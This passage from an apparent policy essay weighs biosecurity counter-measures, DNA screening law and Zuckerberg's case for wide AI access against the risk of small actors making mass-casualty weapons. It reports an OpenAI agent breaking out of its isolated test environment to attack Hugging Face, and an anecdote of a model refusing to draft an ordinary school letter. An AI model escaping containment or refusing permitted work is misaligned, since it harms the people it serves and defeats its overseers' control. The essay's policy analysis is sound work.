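Aum Shinrikyo had more to lose than a loner, because it owned a great deal of property and its leaders wanted to stay out of prison. It also had more people who might have objected. But Asahara's followers obeyed him, and in 1989 they murdered a member who wanted to leave. Bostrom thinks that Aum and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons, would probably have used them. RAND's trade-off offers little reassurance about such groups. Aum was both well funded and ideological, and ScholarPeer reports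 that well-funded groups, like states, are mostly too capable to block, while ideological groups are hard to deter.

Of the differences between individuals and states, the number of actors comes closest to being a difference in kind. The world has about 200 states, and they spend a lot of money watching one another. Groups like Aum are also few, and they are hard to hide because they need recruits, money and buildings, and they make enemies. By March 1995 the Japanese police suspected Aum strongly enough to plan a raid, but the cult attacked two days before the police carried it out.

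## The objection that existing counter-measures are enough

According to this objection, governments can let people learn whatever they like and stop those who are dangerous at another point. A small actor who had learned everything an AI model could teach him would still need materials and a place to work, and he would have to avoid notice until he finished. If he then released a pathogen, doctors and health officials would try to contain it. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, sets out the steps that lead to biological harm so that governments can choose where to intervene. If the objection is right, premise 4, that nothing downstream would stop small actors reliably enough, is false.

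Zuckerberg relies mainly on controlling materials. In Meta's essay, he expects it to be "easier to regulate and control physical components than the spread of knowledge". He asks governments to tighten today's controls and approve new treatments faster, and he doesn't say the current controls are good enough. His comparison is plainly right for nuclear weapons, whose materials are rare, and fairly good for chemical weapons, which take quantities that a supplier might notice. It is weakest for biological weapons, where an AI model's advice would help most, because their starting materials occur in nature.

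Laboratory work is another obstacle. In August, Stanford researchers reported that they had used AI to design new viruses that infect bacteria. Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* (2026) noted that such work still takes a huge amount of manual labour. But this difficulty is not a counter-measure, because no government created it and none can restore it if automation removes it.

### Pathogens and precursor chemicals

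In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a white supremacist in Ohio, ordered plague bacteria by post from a laboratory supplier. The supplier became suspicious, and the authorities recovered the vials before he harmed anyone. Prosecutors charged him with fraud, because American law did not yet forbid private individuals to possess the bacteria. Congress regulated transfers of such organisms the next year, and possession after the anthrax letters. American laboratories that hold any of about 60 listed pathogens and toxins must now register, and the FBI checks the people who handle them.

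In Britain, laboratories must tell the Home Office if they hold listed pathogens, and the police can order extra security. The European Union has safety rules for laboratory workers and controls on exports, but it mostly leaves the security of pathogens to its member states.

These controls work best against outsiders who try to buy or steal an organism, especially smallpox, which no longer exists in nature and is officially kept by only two laboratories. They don't stop insiders such as Ivins, who had permission to work with anthrax, or people who can obtain and grow an organism themselves. Rutgers University warns its researchers that synthetic DNA could remove the need for natural sources or a network of legitimate colleagues. GovAI expects AI to increase the amount of biological work, and therefore the opportunities for unauthorised access to dangerous materials.

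A government can also reduce the number of dangerous organisms that scientists create. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports on an American policy from July that treats some kinds of research as too risky to pursue.

The law on chemicals has larger gaps, partly because many toxic chemicals have ordinary uses. Britain requires members of the public to have a licence for certain poisons and certain ingredients of explosives. The EU restricts public sales of explosives ingredients but has no equivalent rule for toxic chemicals in general. A US federal programme required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks, but Congress let it expire in July 2023 and does not appear to have revived it. Rules about private customers would not have stopped Aum Shinrikyo, which bought its supplies through companies it controlled.

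### DNA orders and the people who place them

Laboratories routinely order DNA from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen orders check who the customer is and compare the sequence with a list of dangerous ones. Private developers wrote the first screening software in the mid-2000s for companies to use voluntarily (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026, *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*). The American government later required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that followed its screening rules (ASPR, *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*).

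A stricter policy replaced the framework on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers will have to use screening software verified by NIST, the federal standards institute. They will also have to check who is buying, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep their records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, will have to refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorised. A scientist who breaks the rules could lose federal funding for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

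But the policy doesn't take full effect until October 2027, and it binds only those who take federal research money, so it leaves out a small actor who buys with his own. Companies that sell to both federally funded and private customers may choose to screen everyone, but a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into a law that covers every supplier. ARI's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) had already asked Congress to make clear that agencies may regulate DNA synthesis, perhaps under the laws that govern dangerous pathogens.

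Support for such a law is unusually broad. GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports a June open letter from scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials. Steph Guerra, the lead author of RAND's August study, says the heads of all the leading AI companies endorsed an approach to screening that month (Guerra, 2026, in *Newly created viruses are a warning*).

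The European Commission proposed compulsory screening in its draft Biotech Act of December 2025, but no EU-wide requirement seems to have been in force by late 2026. Britain's 2024 guidance is voluntary. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers who want American customers would have to meet them.

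Even a universal screening law would have limits. Researchers found that screening software missed some dangerous sequences, a gap they later patched. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once people can easily design new organisms, though it describes this as considerably beyond the AI systems of the time. Screening also does not stop anyone who already has a natural sample.

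### Informants and intelligence

Police can stop a plot that breaks no rules on materials, but only if someone notices it. In 2018 a foreign intelligence service reported a Cologne man's online purchases, and German police arrested him. He had made ricin, a poison that doesn't spread from person to person. Police are more likely to hear about a group, whose members may talk, than about a patient loner with an ordinary-looking laboratory.

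Making a biological or chemical weapon is a crime in the United States, Britain and the EU. Only Britain has a general law against withholding information that might help prevent terrorism. American federal law has no equally broad duty to report, and the rules in the EU vary by country.

The warning signs may also be scattered across companies. An AI company might see an odd conversation and a DNA supplier an odd order, and neither might think it worth reporting. According to ScholarPeer, the RAND study proposes pooling such signs because together they could reveal a pattern. A February biodefence report, republished by The Republic of Agora (2026), recommended a new American unit for intelligence on biological threats.

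Zuckerberg's own plans would make this harder. He wants AI companies to help the police identify people who misuse their systems, but he also promises a private mode in which even Meta can't see what a user's AI agent is doing. People have good reasons to want this privacy, but anyone planning an attack would want it too, and Meta would have no warning signs to share with the police.

### Finding and treating an outbreak

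If an attacker gets past every other safeguard, disease surveillance might still detect the outbreak while it is small. Surveillance works best against illnesses with distinctive symptoms, in places with good laboratories. According to the Belfer Center, health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose that the United States set legal requirements for the coverage and speed of surveillance, and search wastewater for genetic material from any pathogen, including unknown ones. They also propose a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically.

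Vaccines and drugs reduce deaths, but there may not be any that work against a new pathogen. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine that December. This was extraordinarily fast by past standards, but the official death toll had already reached about 1.5 million. Isolation, masks and ventilation can help sooner because nobody has to design a drug first. In a chemical attack, most of the deaths might occur before any help arrived.

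Governments don't always maintain these defences. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled nearly $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, which manufacturers can redesign quickly. The Republic of Agora's biodefence report recommended that Congress renew the main US law on pandemic preparedness.

Legal requirements in late 2026 were uneven:

| Layer | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
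|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous pathogens | Registration and staff checks | Worker safety and export rules; security mostly national | Notification; police can order security |
| Precursor chemicals | Plant-security programme lapsed in 2023 | Limits on public sale of explosives ingredients | Licences for certain poisons and explosives ingredients |
| DNA screening | Tied to federal funding; full force in October 2027 | Proposed | Voluntary guidance |
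| Reporting a suspected plot | No general federal duty | Varies by country | Required for terrorism |
| Disease surveillance | Doctors report to states; states report to the federal government voluntarily | States must report serious cross-border threats | Doctors must report listed diseases |
| Vaccines and treatment | Federal stockpile required | Preparedness plans required | Emergency planning required, but no specific vaccine stockpile |

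A law that requires a plan or a stockpile doesn't guarantee that it will suit the next pathogen.

### RAND's nine defences

RAND's August study proposes nine defences, because its researchers think no single safeguard could stop every kind of attacker. According to Axios, the defences aim to manage access to dangerous information, disrupt access to materials, detect signs of misuse and deter attacks. The study concentrates on preventing a release rather than coping with one.

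Besides DNA screening, Guerra wants to restrict the most dangerous data about viruses, such as records of how deadly or transmissible they are, to scientists who need it. She admits that this could slow research that saves lives. She also wants an early warning system for outbreaks and better forensic methods for tracing an engineered virus to its source. Responding rapidly to natural epidemics would also show publicly that an attack might achieve little.

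ScholarPeer reports that several of the nine defences weaken if the United States acts alone. Those that restrict access are the most vulnerable, since a buyer refused in one country can try another, and data withheld by one institute may be freely available from a foreign one. Early warning also works less well if an outbreak begins where nobody is monitoring for one. Guerra thinks that neither kind of defence can succeed if it covers only "half the globe", and she names China as the country whose cooperation matters most. A country can still vaccinate its people or improve its hospitals whatever its neighbours do.

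The hardest defences would take more than four years to build, so they would not be ready until late 2030 at the earliest. The most likely candidates are forensic tools for engineered viruses and screening that recognises threats not on any list, because Guerra describes both as unfinished. However, Anthropic believes its best model could already help someone with basic training make a known weapon.

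The RAND study is therefore poor support for the claim that existing counter-measures are enough. It presents the danger as manageable if governments, scientists and companies develop the right safeguards. Some of that work needs no new inventions. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (2026), by RAND researchers, lists proper enforcement of existing protections for materials and equipment among its priorities.

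### How layers add up, and how they fail together

Suppose that an attacker has to get past five layers, and each stops half of the attempts that reach it. If the layers are independent, the share that gets through all five is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.031, or about 3 per cent.

Five mediocre defences would do better than one that stopped 90 per cent of attempts. This is the best argument for the objection, because no single defence has to be very good.

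Now suppose that a new tool weakens some of the layers, so that each of those stops only 20 per cent of attempts.

| Layers weakened | Share of attempts that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| One | 5% |
| Three | 13% |
| Five | 33% |

If the tool weakened three layers and doubled the number of attempts, about eight times as many attacks would succeed.

AI could plausibly weaken three layers at once. It might replace an accomplice who would have gone to the police, and it might one day help design an organism that no screening list includes and no existing vaccine covers. Guerra says that models can't yet design viruses that infect humans. AI could also strengthen the layers. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) calls for investment in AI for surveillance, diagnosis, new treatments and screening, and Issues in Science and Technology's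 *Biosecurity for the Age of AI* (2026) argues that AI's solutions deserve at least as much attention as its threats. If AI raised the share of attempts that each of the five layers stops from 50 to 60 per cent, about 1 per cent of attempts would get through.

The 3 per cent figure also depends on the layers being independent. Suppose instead that half of all attackers are trusted insiders whom no layer stops, and the other half are outsiders whom any layer would stop. Tested separately, each layer would still stop half of all attackers. But the other half would get through all five layers, and a sixth of the same kind would stop none of them.

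The example also makes surveillance and medicine look more protective than they are, because they mostly reduce the harm from an attack after it has begun. Health officials could consider an epidemic successfully contained even though it had killed thousands of people, which is already mass destruction.

### Attack and defence in biology

The offence–defence balance describes whether a technology makes attack or defence cheaper and easier. RAND found in August 2025 that biology favours the attacker. According to *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, defenders still had the advantage only in access to resources, and even that might soon change.

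Defenders have to prepare for many agents, places and times, because they don't know which ones an attacker will choose. Vaccine makers have to run trials to show that a vaccine is safe, then manufacture and deliver enough doses. An attacker doesn't have to prove that a weapon is safe, and a contagious organism multiplies on its own. Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI will make this worse, because software may improve as quickly as computer chips have, while the physical equipment that protects people from disease will not.

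Defenders can still win when a technology favours attackers. If defence costs a thousand times as much as attack, a defender with a million times the attacker's money can still afford it. Rich governments therefore have a large advantage over small actors, provided they spend the money in time. The balance between attack and defence also depends on the type of defence. Scientists have to design a vaccine for a particular pathogen, but cleaner indoor air would help against most airborne pathogens, including those nobody has thought of yet.

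Sherwood-Randall and colleagues propose countering the attacker's advantage with "deterrence by resilience", which means making would-be attackers doubt that an attack would succeed, spread or bring any strategic gain. They distinguish this from deterrence by denial, which they think is no longer sufficient. The difference is small, though, and Guerra uses "deterrence by denial" for much the same idea. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues' better argument is that most of the equipment would be worth having even if no attack ever came. A laboratory network built to find an engineered virus, for example, would also find a natural one.

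Resilience would do less to discourage an attacker who was content to kill a few thousand people. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues also don't present resilience as a substitute for withholding the technology. Their recommendations begin with prevention, including federal rules for advanced AI models and tighter access to dangerous biological data.

People who doubt that prevention is possible have a stronger reason to rely on resilience. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten crisis exercises in which 119 officials, analysts and other experts responded to a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. According to ThinkTankWeekly's summary (2026), the exercises suggested that containing advanced AI capabilities was probably infeasible, and participants preferred to expand medical defences and threat detection. But the virus was already spreading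 in the scenario, which naturally drew attention to the response. If containment is infeasible, resilience is necessary, but it may still not be enough.

### Has anyone tested the controls?

No small actor has killed thousands of people with a biological or chemical weapon. The controls may be the reason, but this record would be weak evidence that they work if hardly anyone capable had tried to get past them.

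Bostrom's guess about willing attackers and Righetti's count of capable people together gave an expected 0.09 people both able and willing to start an engineered epidemic. If that is even roughly right, probably nobody has ever seriously tried to start one, so there would have been no successful attacks even if the controls had stopped nobody.

The cases that did test existing counter-measures are not reassuring. Aum's biological weapons failed because of the group's own failings, not Japan's few legal controls on pathogens, and the police were too late to prevent its sarin attacks. If the FBI was right that Ivins carried out the anthrax attacks, the attacker was an authorised user. Harris's case supports the controls better, though a supplier's suspicion stopped him, not a ban on owning plague.

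Police deserve more credit for stopping cruder plots. More than half of the plots in Binder's database never reached an attempt, and many presumably ended in arrest. But most of the plotters had little relevant skill, and the database can't include plots that nobody discovered. The police record against these plotters is therefore weak evidence of how well police would do against people whom an AI model had made more capable.

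Public health is different because natural outbreaks test it constantly. In 2003 health workers contained SARS without a vaccine, using isolation and quarantine, after fewer than 800 reported deaths. They could not contain Covid-19, which spread partly through people who had no symptoms. So the existing defences can stop only some new diseases, and an attacker might release one that they can't stop.

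Premise 4 therefore still holds for contagious weapons, but the case for it is much weaker for nuclear weapons, where controlling materials may be enough. Governments can learn more about the remaining layers without waiting for an attack. Many screeners and suppliers previously just vouched for themselves, but under the new American policy, NIST will test them by trying to get past them.

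## The argument that wide access is itself a protection

Vaccines, police work and the screening of DNA orders could still protect people if dangerous knowledge spread. Zuckerberg goes further and argues that wide access to advanced AI is itself a protection, because people who have it will keep one another in check. If he is right, a government that withheld AI from individuals would take away one of their defences.

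### A balance of power

Zuckerberg thinks no single superintelligence could be benevolent to everyone, however well its makers designed it, because people's values conflict and it would have to favour some over others. He therefore thinks safety must come from a balance of power, in which people and institutions with competing interests check one another, as they do in democracies and markets. He concludes that everyone should have superintelligence.

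In Meta's essay of August 2026, Zuckerberg supports this argument with two thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose. If everybody had one, he expects the courts would be fairer than they are now, when one side can often afford better lawyers. If only one person had a superintelligence for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, people would use it to find and fix the weaknesses in those systems.

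He favors wide but unequal access. Police forces and armies already have more weapons and better intelligence than criminals, and he wants them to keep that advantage. They could run the same AI models on much more computing power, and sometimes they would have better models. Companies would also give the government unfinished versions of new models so that engineers could repair critical systems before the public release.

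Zuckerberg finally argues that restricting what individuals can do leads towards centralisation, so governments should do it only "when truly required". He thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading labs to train powerful models and keep them for themselves, since no other system could then check them.

The lawyer example depends heavily on the court. A lawsuit has two sides, a judge and usually a right of appeal, and the loser survives. The victims of a biological attack don't know they have been attacked until they fall ill. The cybersecurity example is closer to a biological attack, because hackers don't give notice either.

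More computing power can help defenders who are short of ideas, but it doesn't relieve a shortage of hospital beds. Zuckerberg also accepts that an AI system improving itself might get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and overtake rivals with far more hardware. He raises this as a worry about an AI that escapes everyone's control, but it also means that defenders with the most hardware would not always be ahead.

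In a September post, Zuckerberg (2026) added that labs have good reasons to make their models safe, because nobody wants an agent that doesn't do what they ask and because labs are liable for harm. The first reason does not protect against a customer who wants to kill people, because he also wants an agent that does what he asks. Liability is more relevant, but no company could pay the damages for a million deaths.

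### What Zuckerberg says about biology

Zuckerberg argues that defenders must have more power and resources than attackers, both in cybersecurity and against biological and chemical risks, but his specific advice for the two areas differs. On cybersecurity, he writes that the long-term answer "isn't to withhold capabilities". On biology and chemistry, he asks for "additional humility" and relies on safer models, controls on materials and faster approval of treatments. He would change this strategy if harmful cases appeared, but in the long run he expects faster science to solve the problem.

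He had separated the two subjects more plainly in July, in a Wall Street Journal op-ed, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (Zuckerberg, 2026). *AI CEOs* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes him as accepting that "biological risks" might need "more coordination between governments and other institutions", but arguing that wide access to open-source tools would be a better answer to most other risks. The Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026) took this to mean coordination on how companies deploy advanced models. A year earlier, he had written that Meta must be "careful about what we choose to open-source", as reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'* (Nolan, 2025).

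David Wroe, a fellow at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, complained in the week of the op-ed that Zuckerberg had "exempted" biological threats from his own strategy. Wroe's article appeared in The Strategist and then on Open Forum as *Balance of terror*. "Exempted" fairly describes Zuckerberg's July position but fits his August essay less well, because there he brought biology back under his general rule about stronger defenders. But none of his specific measures for biology requires giving individuals more access, and one of them, reducing the risk in the models, is a mild form of withholding.

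### Howard and Buterin

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made a similar argument three years earlier in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He was replying to a white paper that proposed safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most powerful models. Howard compared a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, because nobody can guarantee that people won't misuse any of them. He argued that a regulator who required such a guarantee would have to limit the public to a restricted service while a few companies kept the full model.

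The people with the full model would have far more power than everyone else. Anyone who wanted money or power would try to get the model by joining one of the companies, stealing it, bribing someone, or spending the roughly $100 million it then cost to train one. Howard thought that the model would end up with the rich and the unscrupulous, and that the rest of society would have no comparable means of defending itself.

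He asked his readers to trust people in general, as Enlightenment thinkers had when they asked what would happen if everyone could vote. But a vote is a poor comparison for a weapon. One malicious voter in a million changes almost nothing because the majority decides an election, whereas one malicious person could start an epidemic whatever the majority wanted.

Howard's point about theft is a good reason not to rely on secrecy alone, but thieves and corrupt insiders are far fewer than the general public. He also believed there was plenty of time, citing a forecast that gave transformative AI less than a 1 per cent chance of arriving by 2043. Zuckerberg now expects superintelligence within a few years. Howard wanted governments to secure chemical laboratories and DNA printers rather than restrict the world's computers, and called this a "much smaller and less invasive job". He is probably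 right, but that work is still unfinished.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, also distrusts central control. Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site, quotes him objecting to plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He wants to speed up the technologies that make protecting people easier than attacking them, including defences against disease. He calls this "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he gave a political reason for it, saying that island powers that traded by sea were more likely to value freedom and openness, whereas the outlook on the Mongolian steppe was "kill or be killed".

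Buterin's case is easier to defend than Zuckerberg's because he distinguishes between technologies. Someone can want every household to have clean air and secure computers without wanting every household to have an expert virologist. Coinlive reports that in January 2025 he also proposed restraints on AI, including making its users, deployers and developers legally responsible for harm and building a global "soft pause" mechanism into industrial AI hardware.

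### Software and disease

The arithmetic that makes a rare attacker nearly certain in a large population does the same for a rare defender. Suppose that each of a million people has a one in 100,000 chance of noticing a particular flaw in a program. The chance that at least one of them notices it is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 99.995 per cent.

Only one person needs to fix a flaw if everyone else can copy the repair. This is a real advantage of wide access, and Zuckerberg uses it to explain why widely used open-source software has proved more secure.

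But attackers are looking for flaws too. Suppose that 999 out of every 1,000 people searching are defenders, and that they all search equally well. A defender will find any given flaw first 99.9 per cent of the time, but if there are 5,000 serious flaws, attackers will still find about five first. Having many defenders is therefore enough only if the repair also reaches everybody about as quickly and cheaply as the attack does, and society can survive the attacks that succeed.

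Software often meets both conditions, though not always easily. In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, including many in British hospitals. Microsoft had released a free fix two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. A British researcher, working on his own initiative, stopped most of the spread within a day by registering a web address he found in the program's code. The hospitals cancelled thousands of appointments and then recovered.

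Howard could cite WannaCry too, because it exploited a weakness that the US National Security Agency had discovered and kept secret for years, until an unknown group published the agency's hacking tools.

A more recent incident also supports Zuckerberg's argument. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be in an isolated test environment attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Keeping the agent from the public did not prevent the attack, and Zuckerberg notes that Hugging Face relied on widely available open models to repair its systems.

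A contagious disease meets neither condition reliably. Designing a vaccine can be very fast. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine within two days of the publication of the virus's genome, and could have emailed it anywhere in the world. Trials and manufacturing took up most of the next eleven months. A million more people with AI models might have sped up the design, but they could have done much less to shorten the months that followed. The faster approvals that Zuckerberg wants would shorten only part of those months.

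In Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays*, a discussion group made a related point about Buterin. The group agreed that many intuitions from software don't carry over cleanly to the physical world. Copying a program takes nothing from anyone who already has it, but two people can't eat the same apple. Vaccine doses can't be shared that way either, and a death can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup.

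Protection against disease also depends unusually heavily on what other people do. Tech Policy Press criticises Zuckerberg for picturing society as billions of individuals who each pursue their own goals with an assistant. This criticism matters less for cybersecurity, where a person who repairs his own computer is safer whatever his neighbours do. But a personal assistant can't give someone a disease surveillance network, and vaccines work best when most other people have them too.

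Defenders may also get the technology too late. In the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says one of his fears is that a "bad guy" will get superintelligence first and misuse it before the rest of the world has a powerful enough version. Zuckerberg's plan to give the government early versions of new models makes sense for software, because engineers can repair a lot in a few weeks, but vaccine makers can't do much in that time. He also warns that delaying American releases by even a month could end the United States' lead.

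Buterin is optimistic partly because people reduced smog, acid rain and the damage to the ozone layer. But each of those problems built up over years, and nobody was trying to make them worse. Zuckerberg's promise to change the strategy if harmful cases appear also depends on companies still being able to change it. A company can add a restriction to a model on its own servers overnight, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

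Wide access to good AI models should still help more scientists develop better tests and treatments for disease, and Zuckerberg is right that this could reduce the danger over time. But that benefit comes mainly from people who do biological research. Giving everyone else the same help with pathogens would add many potential attackers but do little to help develop vaccines.

### The critics

Wroe compares Zuckerberg's argument to the American slogan that only "a good guy with a gun" can stop a bad guy with one, and asks readers to imagine giving very big guns to all 8.3 billion people on Earth. The comparison is unfair for software, because a gun owner can only shoot back, whereas people can use an AI model to fix a vulnerability before anyone exploits it. For disease, the comparison may be too generous to Zuckerberg, because an armed bystander occasionally stops a gunman, but nobody can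 stop an epidemic by starting another.

Wroe also points out that Cold War strategists spent whole careers working out how to keep the peace between essentially two nuclear powers. He doubts that billions of people with superintelligence would settle into a stable balance, and fears a period of "carnage" even if they did. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, published by the magazine The Argument, has the same worry. He calls a world in which everyone, good or evil, has "something like a machine god in their pockets" a "war of all against all".

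That phrase comes from Thomas Hobbes, who used it to describe life without a government strong enough to keep order. Zuckerberg can reply that he wants such a government, with more computing power than any criminal. This reply works where the police can respond in time or engineers can repair the damage, but it doesn't address a first attack that nobody expects.

Wroe's least convincing point is that if the most dangerous use of AI needs a special exception, the strategy can't be very reliable for cybersecurity either. Software and disease differ so much that a strategy could easily work for one and fail for the other.

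In Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon*, Casey Newton focuses on the first attack, objecting that Zuckerberg never explains how his framework would handle "a harm we can’t iterate our way out of", such as an engineered pandemic or a catastrophic cyberattack. Newton, who discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, is right about pandemics but a little unfair about cyberattacks, which early government access is meant to prevent. The best reply is that people can't iterate their way out of a permanent dictatorship either, and that Newton's preference for caution might make one more likely.

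Another critic, Brendan Luyt, attacks Zuckerberg's record in a piece for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. In 2015 Zuckerberg defended subsidised Facebook access for developing countries as a way to support people's rights, but UN investigators later documented Facebook's role in spreading hate speech in Myanmar. Luyt concludes that Zuckerberg can't assume that broad access benefits humanity.

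Myanmar is an awkward example for both sides. Luyt blames Facebook for amplifying harmful content and failing to moderate it. Because one company controlled that system, Zuckerberg could call this a failure of centralisation. But millions of people in Myanmar had access to Facebook, and they didn't protect the minority that others were using it to attack. A balance of power depends on potential victims being able to defend themselves and on their neighbours wanting to help.

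Newton and Yank-Jacobs note that Zuckerberg's proposals suit Meta's business. That is a reason to check his claims carefully, but claims by a rival who profits from selling restricted models need the same scrutiny. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long wanted to distribute AI widely, makes a more damaging criticism. According to Shimabukuro (2026), he replied that balancing power among a system's users does not balance power over the system itself. Meta would still be in control if everyone's assistant ran on its machines under its licence.

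Zuckerberg has partly anticipated this. He has given Meta's independent directors the power to approve its criteria for releasing models and to review each release, because he doesn't think he should decide alone. But he acknowledges that Meta is founder-controlled, so the directors' independence may depend on his restraint. The open-source models he has promised would reduce Meta's control much more, including its control over dangerous capabilities.

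### What a monopoly could do

Even Newton thinks concentrated AI power "really is terrifying". Zuckerberg wrote in July that if only a handful of institutions had superintelligence, they would gain "a controlling influence over economics, science and politics", even if they meant well. A company in that position could outcompete every other business. If its assistants were most people's main source of information, it could also influence what they believed.

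A government could do more harm if it used AI to carry out its orders. Hitler depended on people who could ignore his demolition orders, but a ruler whose soldiers, police and clerks were AI systems might not need anyone's cooperation. Howard feared that such a ruler's surveillance could make even violent revolution impossible.

Governments have done enormous harm without superintelligence. By most estimates, the famine of 1959 to 1961 that followed Mao Zedong's policies killed at least 15 million people, more than 20,000 times the confirmed deaths in Binder's database of non-state attacks. Someone who judges by this record has good reason to fear governments more than individuals, although individuals have never had a comparable ability to cause harm.

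Governments can already decide who has access to AI. Digital Watch's *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models, days after launching them, in response to an American export-control directive. Access returned on 1 July, and the officials may have had good reasons, but a single order to one company was enough to cut off all the models' users.

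Righetti's central estimates give a rough idea of how much risk from individuals a person might accept to avoid tyranny. In his AI scenario, engineered epidemics cause about 21,000 more expected deaths a year than in his baseline (0.85 per cent of 2.5 million). Suppose withholding AI from individuals would prevent all these deaths, and a lasting tyranny would be as bad as 30 million deaths. Withholding AI would then do more harm than good if it raised the yearly chance of such a tyranny by more than about one in 1,400. Nobody can measure political risks that finely, so a person who fears tyranny can reasonably accept some danger from individuals.

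The strength of that reasoning depends on what the government or company withholds. Reserving superintelligence for a few institutions could easily raise the annual risk of tyranny by one in 1,400. Refusing to help customers with dangerous pathogens seems much less likely to raise it that much, because the refusal gives a company no control over their votes or jobs.

The best argument against narrow restrictions is that they tend to grow. Zuckerberg says one leading model refused to help draft a letter to prospective parents at a school on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. Customers have reason to worry if the company that decides what is dangerous also decides what is merely objectionable. This is a reason to have a law define narrowly what is dangerous and let the courts enforce its limits.

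People who fear tyranny also have their own reason to want to prevent mass attacks. Within seven weeks of September 11, the US Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded the government's surveillance powers. After an attack that killed a million people, voters might accept almost any measure presented as a way to prevent another.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns both that AI could upset the balance of power between states and that the spread of capable "AI hackers and virologists" would make it easier for rogue actors to cause a catastrophe.

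A monopoly can also be limited without giving everyone the dangerous part of the technology. Yank-Jacobs notes that Meta is one of five companies that own two-thirds of the world's computing power, a concentration that competition law could address directly. ForkLog reports that Buterin favours "hostile interoperability", in which outsiders build products that work with a dominant company's system without its permission. Customers could then leave the company more easily.

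## The comparison with firearms and the law on weapons of mass destruction

By comparing Zuckerberg's plan to handing out very big guns, Wroe assumes that there are some guns nobody should own. The United States is a good test of that assumption because it protects private weapons ownership more strongly than almost any other country. If even American law bans private individuals from having some weapons, the claim that individuals should not have a mass-destruction capability is less radical than it sounds. It is harder to say whether the same reasoning applies to an AI model, which most people use for things like homework and computer code.

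### From handguns to nerve agents

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep a handgun at home for self-defence. Two years later, the Court ruled by the same margin that states and cities must also respect that right (Teaching American History, *District of Columbia v. Heller*).

Congress regulates more destructive weapons more tightly. The National Firearms Act of 1934 requires owners to register machine guns and silencers with the federal government. In 1968 Congress extended the requirement to "destructive devices", which include bombs, grenades and most guns with a barrel wider than half an inch. Collectors can still legally own a grenade launcher in much of the country, but they must register each explosive grenade separately. Since 1986, a private person may own a machine gun only if it was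 registered before May of that year, so the legal supply can't grow.

No private American may own a chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapon on any terms. But the main federal statute on weapons of mass destruction also covers destructive devices, such as bombs and grenades. Prosecutors used it against Dzhokhar Tsarnaev, one of two brothers whose homemade bombs killed three people at the Boston Marathon in 2013. A collector may lawfully own a registered grenade, but the law treats it as a weapon of mass destruction if he throws it at someone.

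Britain is much stricter about ordinary weapons. In 1996 a man shot dead 16 children and their teacher at a primary school in Dunblane, and Parliament then banned almost all private handguns in England, Scotland and Wales. Anyone who wants a rifle needs a certificate from the police, who don't normally accept self-defence as a good reason for having one. Even pepper spray is a prohibited weapon, under the same section of the Firearms Act as machine guns, whereas the American statute on chemical weapons exempts it.

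| Weapon | United States | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Pepper spray | Legal, with some state limits | Banned |
| Hunting rifle | Legal for most adults | Police certificate |
| Handgun | Constitutional right | Almost all banned |
| AR-15-style rifle | Legal in most states | Banned |
| Machine gun | Only if registered before May 1986 | Banned |
| Grenade | Federal registration and tax | Banned |
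| Chemical, biological, nuclear or radiological weapon | Serious crime | Serious crime |

The two countries disagree about every row except the last.

### "Dangerous and unusual" weapons

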